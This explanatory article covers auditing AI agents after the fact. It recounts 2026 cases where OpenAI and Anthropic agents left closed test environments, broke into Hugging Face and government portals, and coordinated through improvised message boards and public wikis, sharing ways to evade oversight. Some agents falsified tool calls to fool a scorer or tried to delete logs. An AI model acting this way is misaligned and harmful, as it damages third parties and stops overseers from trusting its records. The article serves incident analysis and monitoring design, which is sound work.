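# Auditing AI Systems After the Fact: Code, Internal Representations and Harm Discovered Late

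## What an audit after the fact is and what it works from

An after-the-fact audit of an AI system examines what the system did and why, and begins once the action is over. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for what it does, usually carries out the audit, sometimes with help from outside investigators. People in aviation and medicine have long traced accidents back to their causes in this way, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed doing the same for AI in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

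Operators need such audits because they often discover harm late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 old test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also unaware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

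### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. It uses a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model processes enormous amounts of data during training, and when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A large model has billions of weights, and no engineer chooses them by hand. When training ends, the developer has a file of these weights, and the same file can serve every user.

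As the network turns input text into output text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, or internal representations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these encode what the model is processing, but that people cannot easily decode them. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations depend on the particular text and disappear unless someone saves them. Weeks later, an investigator who still has the weights and the exact text can run the text through the network again and get essentially the same activations.

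Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought.

A model by itself can only produce text. To make an agent, which works through a task in many steps, developers add software called scaffolding that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. A single action, such as running a command or opening a web page, is called a tool call. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the process as a loop that calls the model, executes the requested tools, appends the results to the conversation and repeats. In coding agents, and in the robot agents of *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a response with no tool call ends the task. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The transcript is the stored record of the run, containing the model's text, its tool calls and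 the results it received.

This loop happens to be convenient for auditors. The software hands the growing record back to the model at every step, so the transcript also shows what the model had in front of it when it acted. (The match is not always perfect. Scaffolding may trim a long record to fit what the model can take in, or discard a badly formed tool call, which is why Ezell and colleagues want operators to store the inputs and outputs of each component separately.)

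### What one run leaves behind

In an invented example, a city library asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its list of 40,000 members. The agent's first tool call lists the files in a folder, and its second opens the membership table. The agent then writes in its chain of thought that two entries with the same surname, address and date of birth must belong to the same person. It writes and runs a short script that merges such entries, which removes 612 rows. Its last tool call sends a message to the agent that manages library cards, reporting that the list is clean. The agent then announces that it has removed 612 duplicates, and the run ends. Six weeks later a mother complains that one of her twins can no longer borrow books, because the script merged the twins' entries.

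The library has a fair amount of evidence. The transcript contains the instruction, the reasoning about surnames and birth dates, and every tool call with its result. The library's computers separately logged which account opened the table and when the rows changed. The agent's software did not produce those logs, so an auditor can check the transcript against them. The script is still in the folder, and a technician can run it on an old backup to see which 612 rows it removes. The message is still in the other agent's transcript.

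Investigators can also rerun the model from any point in the afternoon's transcript, as often as they like, which they couldn't do with a human employee. Ezell and colleagues note that this requires the same version of the model and the same runtime settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The library probably rents the model from a developer and has no access to the weights. If so, it can do a black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box audit, which also uses weights and activations, needs the developer's cooperation.

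All of this depends on someone having kept the records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for thirty days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. They also reported that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If a complaint arrived after six weeks, records kept for only thirty days would be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

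*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log more than inputs and actions, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Ordinary logging can capture only what the model wrote down about these, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced the action.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

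The library had two earlier chances to save the twin's card. Before the run, it could have steered the agent by telling it never to merge entries with different first names, or by giving it only a copy of the table to work on. During the run, somebody could have used real-time monitoring, which means checking a system's actions while it is still working and can be stopped, and halted the agent when the script appeared.

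In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh compare these two practices with what they call post-hoc auditing. They drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary lab work in a way that scientists would accept. The team set repeatable tasks, ran the agents, and then reviewed the outputs, logs and failures.

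In one task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a small LED was on and when it was off. The lab's norm was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted error, and the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Checking only the output would have missed the mistake, and the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another set of flies.

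So auditors have to read the record of how the work was done, which can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The question was trivial, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and the log came to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read. At that rate, one reader would need about 35 working years to read the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. The relevant records are also scattered among plans, tool calls and memory, and even a complete set may not show why an agent dropped a constraint or changed its strategy halfway. The primer advises against asking the agent to explain itself afterwards, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

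Live monitoring has the same reading problem, with added time pressure, because the agent's plan changes while the watcher is still working out the last step. Builders also tend to display whatever is easy to display, such as a scrolling log of tool calls. People may not be watching closely either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early evidence that people who work with coding agents mostly engage with them quickly and intuitively.

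Even an attentive watcher would miss some errors. In another of the lab's tasks, the agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without an error and the graph looks fine. To catch such problems, the researcher chose a few signals that would look wrong if an earlier step had gone wrong. For instance, he plotted the left and right front legs together because they should alternate in a walking fly. This catches some mistakes with little effort, but it can miss a shift of one frame.

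The fieldwork supports the primer's claims about auditing better than its claims about monitoring. The lab team did not watch its agents continuously, so the primer's argument that live oversight is "exceptionally difficult" rests largely on other people's research. That argument is also about oversight by humans, but operators can use software instead. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour behind its own incidents, although by then it knew what to look for.

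People steering an agent have to decide how much to tell it in advance. The lab team argued over minimal prompts, which gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and maximal prompts, which added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. With a minimal prompt, the agent had to guess at the method. With a maximal one, the project's supervisor worried that the scientists might "smuggle a solution" into the question and then credit the agent with finding it. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse on the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more text and so cost more. Steering also depends on foresight, since people can't give instructions about cases they haven't thought of, and on the agent keeping to its limits. In 2024, while testing a research agent called The AI Scientist, the company Sakana AI found that it had tried to get round a time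 limit.

Passi and Singh think none of the three can replace the others, and they want organisations to secure access to logs and a right to independent review before adopting an agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues similarly that no single point in time supplies all the evidence an audit requires. An auditor can use only what someone chose to record before anything went wrong.

### The four questions

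To find out what happened, the library must establish which 612 entries the script merged, when it merged them, and how many of them belonged to different people. It can learn most of this from backups and logs.

The library has to find out whether its own system did it, since a member of staff may have tidied the list by hand that month, or a supplier's software may have access to the same table. To check, it has to match the tool calls in the transcript against the accounts and times in the computers' own logs. If the second agent cancelled cards because of the first one's message, the library also has to decide how to treat that agent. *Auditable Agents* defines auditability to include attributing responsibility, along with reconstructing what a system did and checking whether it complied with policy.

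Auditors also ask what else the agent did. The complaint concerned one child, but the agent may have used the same rule to clean other branches' lists. A search for similar cases can grow very large. After Anthropic found that its July review had missed an incident, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors, meaning visible flaws in how an agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The last term does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind. At the library, training may have favoured quick and tidy solutions, the instruction did not mention families, and the agent left the first names out of the comparison, although they were in the table. All three can be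 true at once, and each suggests a different repair.

The audit can easily find the line in the agent's merging script that compares surname, address and date of birth and ignores first names. If a programmer had written that line, the library could ask her why, and the inquiry would soon be over. Finding out why the model wrote it is harder, because nobody at the developer wrote a rule about duplicates or twins. Training adjusted billions of weights until the model did well on its training tasks, and whatever rule it followed at the library lies somewhere in those weights, where the auditors can't simply read it.

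The model can answer questions about itself, but its answers may be wrong. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. In 2025, this kind of tracing took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words and captured only a fraction of the computation.

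Knowing how a model was trained does not necessarily explain its behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The company had a complete record of its changes, but could say only that several of them, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Anthropic has since revised its first explanation of incidents involving its own models, because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

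Investigators can experiment on a learned system. Using a method called resampling, the library could re-run the model from the moment before it wrote the script, with a one-sentence note added to the table that some members are twins, and count how often it still merges them. If the merging stops, the library knows that the note would have saved the card. It still does not know what rule the model was following, or what the model will do with a father and son who share a name.

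## How long operators took to learn what their agents had done

An audit can start only once the operator knows there is something to audit. The discovery delay is the time between an AI system's action and its operator understanding what happened. It includes the time before anyone at the operator sees a sign of the action, such as an alert or a complaint, and the time people then take to work out what the sign means. The operator may take more time to tell those affected. At the invented library, six weeks passed before the mother complained, and the library would have needed more time to connect her complaint with the script.

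It helps to count these intervals separately because they need different remedies. Better alarms give an earlier signal, but they don't help much if the people who receive it can't tell what it means. OpenAI had that problem in the summer of 2026, while Anthropic had no alarm.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI published most of the known dates in a technical report on 26 August.

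OpenAI meant the agents to work separately in closed environments, but they could all install software from a shared internal server. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on that server asking for a file it could not find. Other agents came across such notes the next day and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also bypassed the restrictions on internet access. Around that date, two weeks after the first note, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

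On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation, and it continued.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other evidence that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started a replacement. OpenAI reported the flaw to the developer of the server software on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

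OpenAI says the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, starts with an action on 9 July and ends on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut off network access. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

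Shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected with the server. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's server during its investigation. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

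The length of the delay depends on where the count starts. The link on 20 July came 9 days after the first intrusion on 11 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and about 55 days after the internal team's observation around 26 May. Of the 9 days after the first intrusion, 8 passed before OpenAI's own alert on 19 July and 1 after it. If Hugging Face's post of 16 July counts as the first signal instead, the split is 5 days and 4.

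For 9 days, OpenAI failed to recognise harm that its agents were doing, or had done, to somebody else. It had a warning for 55 days without understanding it, and 46 of those days passed before the break-in began. The 55-day delay is more troubling, because understanding the warning in June could have prevented the break-in, whereas a faster response in mid-July could only have revealed it sooner.

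### Why the early signals led nowhere

OpenAI says that, at the time of the July outage, the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet an internal team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the security team opened its July investigation. Their information did not reach the people who were deciding what the outage meant.

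Each group also saw activity that had a fairly ordinary explanation. The June responders saw scanning during an evaluation that asks models to attack software, where some scanning is expected. That would be a natural reason to let the evaluation continue, though OpenAI has not given it as the reason. The July responders saw a compromised server, so they closed the hole, replaced the server and told the vendor. This was a sensible response to a compromised server, but it did not explain why agents that were meant to work alone had been helping each other get out, which a security team might not think to ask. OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require alignment, safety, security and training specialists to work together.

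The replacement server started with an empty message board, which removed the most visible evidence from daily view. But OpenAI had preserved the old storage, so the notes were presumably still available.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had software monitoring the agents' chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. After a page, the team would still have had to work out what the agents were doing. The responders of 27 June investigated an alert competently and found the message board,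 but let the evaluation carry on.

The amount of data made it harder for operators to learn what their agents had done. OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and its staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, according to four people familiar with its practices cited in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a July Reuters story in The Straits Times.

### Anthropic's four incidents

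Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. The same day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on Monday 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and the partner that had built the test environments. Anthropic needed only about a day to understand the basic facts, but the earliest incident dated from April, so 12 to 16 weeks had passed before the review began.

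Anthropic needed only one day partly because OpenAI's disclosure had shown it what to search for. In that time it learned only what the models had done, and studying why they did it took much longer.

By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own transcripts. Hugging Face's security team caught its intruder within days, but many victims won't. A parent whose child's library card stops working will probably tell the library, but a company may never find out that somebody has copied part of its database.

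Anthropic did not notice the problem earlier partly because it and its evaluation partner both believed that the test environments had no internet connection, when the partner's machines did have one. The company's checks on evaluations were also thin. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A sample can easily miss a problem this rare, which affected six of the 141,006 runs in the July review.

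Even the full review missed an incident. It had relied on an AI agent to search for material about such incidents, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and had been in the company's records for six to eight months.

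The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking whether the environment was sealed would not have revealed the problem.

### Cases that outsiders found first

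OpenAI's agents had also left traces on public websites. In late August a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, went looking for unauthorised agent activity and found it on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but agents had now made more than 15,000. The agents had been sharing answers to timed research tasks and ways to avoid restrictions and oversight.

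Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the agents made their first test edits on wiki software on 11 May and began posting to DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. The moderator noticed the posts after nine days, far sooner than any of Anthropic's victims noticed a problem, but apparently took them for a nuisance to clear up rather than something to report to an AI company.

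It is still disputed when OpenAI learned what its agents had done. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) broke the story on 4 September, citing two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The researchers suspect that the company knew much earlier. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports their observation that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with known OpenAI addresses had looked at the site. This suggests that OpenAI knew by then, but the edits would also have stopped if a training run had ended on schedule.

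OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, 104 days after the first posts on DseWiki, but did not say when it had found out. If it knew by 22 June, it found out within about a month and then said nothing in public for 75 days. If it learned only in August, it failed to detect the episode for most of the 104 days. These two possibilities would call for quite different fixes.

Researchers found more sites within hours. The German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd usernames and repeated phrases (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). By 9 September, researchers had found at least a dozen more sites, including a chemistry wiki run by a high school teacher (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). A volunteer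 group counted 14. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had yet traced most of them to a particular company. Outsiders can read what agents leave in public, but they usually can't tell who was running the agents, and settling that requires the operator's own records.

Later in September, the research lab Transluce similarly searched government websites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education site. Transluce also found activity on other federal and state sites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said it had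 found no sign that they had reached non-public SEC information.

### What OpenAI found in its older records

After July, OpenAI began reviewing its old training and evaluation records much more widely, and some of the longest delays come from this work. On 16 September it published six cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the oldest dates from October 2025, when a model that could not find a source for an answer uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. This appears to be the case that Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists as discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to find it and another 114 days to publish it.

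On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal and opened both public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI identified the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, and informed the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days. Australian officials said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

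The table sets out the cases with enough published dates for a comparison.

| Case | Act to first signal | Signal to understanding | Understanding to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board, from 12 May | about 14 days | about 55 days | 1 day, to the public |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | 1 day | same day |
| Anthropic's earliest April incident | 12 to 16 weeks | 1 day | 3 days |
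| Anthropic's January incident | 6 to 8 months, up to understanding | counted at left | date not published |
| Australian health portal, 18 June | 54 days, up to understanding | counted at left | 30 days |

These figures probably understate the typical delay, because a table like this includes only incidents that somebody has found. If Anthropic had stopped looking after its July review, the January incident would be missing and the company's record would look better.

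The number of further cases is unclear. Daily Pakistan's *ChatGPT Privacy Scare as over Users Pictures Leaked by OpenAI AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's review had found roughly two dozen undesirable behaviours by mid-September, but the article dates the Hugging Face break-in to 2025, so its figures need some caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September. Many of these will presumably turn out to be trivial. Other companies also reported similar incidents months after they happened, including Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to The Indian Express.

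By September, OpenAI was at least getting alerts much faster. On the 20th, an agent in a training environment got round network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax, a monitoring system flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. When OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found that reviewers had misread some alerts. If an agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, reviewers could conclude that it had never got out, even though it had contacted outside services.

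### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters' sources said the company realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public. The later chronology supports both accounts. OpenAI's own tool raised the 19 July alert, but by then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and published a notice about it, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's information to confirm the match.

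OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day says "should have". In the blog post, OpenAI is admitting a failure of judgement. The events of 27 June support that stronger wording, because responders already knew by then that the agents were communicating through the server.

People disagree more sharply about how OpenAI handled incidents it already knew about. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had described before. OpenAI also said that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited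 to collect several cases into one report. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers behind the wiki report, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI's point about standards has some merit. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. But the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse when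 someone has asked directly. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

Outsiders have had little chance to check why the early signals failed. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the incident, but Nolan reports that it limited their review to roughly the week of the break-in. The internal team's observation in May and the decision of 27 June fall outside that week, so the public account of them comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

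## Records of what an agent did, and searching them

An auditor can conclude only what the surviving records support. Some records leave out the crucial fact, and agents have put false entries into others. Even a complete and accurate archive may be too large for people to read, so operators use AI models to do much of the reading, and these models also make mistakes.

### What a usable record contains

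*Auditable Agents* lists five properties that a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Its running example is a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have.

The first property, action recoverability, means that the record has enough detail to reconstruct each important action. A log lacks that detail if it shows that the agent queried the customer database but not what it asked for or what came back. Lifecycle coverage means that the record also captures the circumstances of each action. Suppose a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, and the agent then reworded it and got a person's approval. An auditor who saw only the final email couldn't tell whether the agent had complied with the policy or found a way around it.

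Policy checkability means that an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent kept to the rules. The paper treats a rule as a test on the log that can return comply, violate or undecidable. It proves that the result is always undecidable if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains. People designing a log can easily forget this. If the library requires staff to approve every deletion but its software doesn't record approvals, nobody can check the rule afterwards, however many other events the software records.

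Responsibility attribution means an auditor can follow the chain from the person who gave the instruction, through each agent and tool, to the result. Evidence integrity means nobody can alter the record unnoticed, and the paper grades it from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, people can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At level 2, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow. At level 3, the entries also carry digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the operator's system.

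The paper defines a verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν the ruling, r the responsible party and σ the guarantee of integrity. A verdict missing any of these is incomplete or untrustworthy. The paper treats the speed of discovery as a measure of audit quality, not as part of the verdict, so a system can count as auditable even if its operator takes eight months to notice a problem.

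The paper's evidence that today's agents fall short is indirect, because it comes from security weaknesses rather than from measurements of logs. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. A system with such weaknesses is less likely to produce records that an auditor can trust.

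There is better evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. One program checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained log entry for it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The program recorded which agent made a call but not everyone upstream who had led to it, so its records showed only part of the chain of responsibility.

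The paper also describes a method auditors can use when the logs are missing. It plants a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test, with all identifying details stripped out, it attributed only about 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The signal has to be installed in advance, so it helps only operators who planned for losing their logs. The scanner, the checking program and the hidden signal all appear to have been developed for this paper, so independent tests would be useful.

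### How METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's records

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) assesses records from a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 30 July and 16 August for the investigation.

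OpenAI gave the investigators two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and the investigators identified about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). By the investigators' count, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

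OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed to estimate what was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that posted each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For another 6, it found the agent that had probably written the message, but not the action. Most of those actions were missing because the transcript stopped too early or because the agent's software environment had reset and wiped its recent history. The search found no author for the remaining message.

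From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample roughly supports both figures. If these agents had written only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one message from another source about 4% of the time. The 93 exact matches are compatible with the transcripts having captured between about 86% and 97% of the activity. A separate calculation is consistent with this, suggesting that resets had removed 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after they found the board.

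However, the test can only measure activity on the board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for text that would appear in the transcript of any agent using the board. The search would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and the sample of messages couldn't have revealed the omission. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, but their scans suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

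An earlier version of the test had already shown that a set of transcripts was incomplete. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to find who wrote 15 messages about the attack and succeeded for only 3. OpenAI succeeded for 6 of the 15, then tried about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some misses, it estimated that the dataset contained roughly 30% of the activity. The 285 transcripts contained plenty of dramatic material, and without this test a reader could easily have assumed they covered most of what happened.

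The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. But the known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered times close to other known ones, which are easier to estimate.

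Errors of that size can change which agent appears to have acted first. The investigators found that at least three agents seemed to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose demonstration spread. They could not tell whether other agents had ignored these earlier attempts or the reconstructed times were wrong.

### False entries in the transcripts

Agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. In the reasoning the investigators examined, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Many agents had tried to change entries already in their transcripts, but the investigators found none that succeeded.

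The true number is probably somewhat higher. An earlier sweep for deception missed the false entries, and the sweep that found the 96 missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. More skilful falsification would also be harder to see. The investigators argue that if agents had progressed to that level, there would probably be some cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. They looked for such cases and found none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same sweeps that missed simpler cases.

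The investigators had a similar worry about the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control over the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages before 14 July, but never saw an attempt succeed. They had no transcripts from the later takeover, so they could not check what happened then.

OpenAI appears to contradict the finding about false entries. It acknowledges in its technical report that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see". OpenAI presumably knew about the finding, because the investigators had sent it a draft that included it on 19 August, a week before both reports came out.

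The two statements may refer to different logs. This is easy to accept where graders are concerned, because the investigators understood that OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading transcripts. For monitors, OpenAI would need a second log that the agents could not reach and that recorded the commands that actually ran. Alternatively, OpenAI may mean only that no agent altered a log after the software had written it. The two reports would then agree, but a monitor reading the log would still have seen false entries. Or OpenAI may have been describing its wider review of training and evaluation runs, without counting these 96 cases among the attempts it observed.

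OpenAI could settle the matter by naming the log its monitors read and comparing it with the 96 transcripts. If that log has the real commands where the transcripts have false ones, both statements are true. If it has the same false commands, OpenAI's statement is too strong.

Signatures and chained fingerprints would not have prevented this. They protect an entry only from the moment the software writes it, so a false entry would have been signed like any other. Operators also need to record actions somewhere the agent can't interfere with. METR argues in an October 2026 post, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. METR also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment and found several new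 vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's main problem in July was that it had 141,006 runs to review. It also wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses its own queries and follows up whatever looks promising instead of applying the same test to every transcript. This can be very fast, but it leaves unread any transcript the agent doesn't choose to open.

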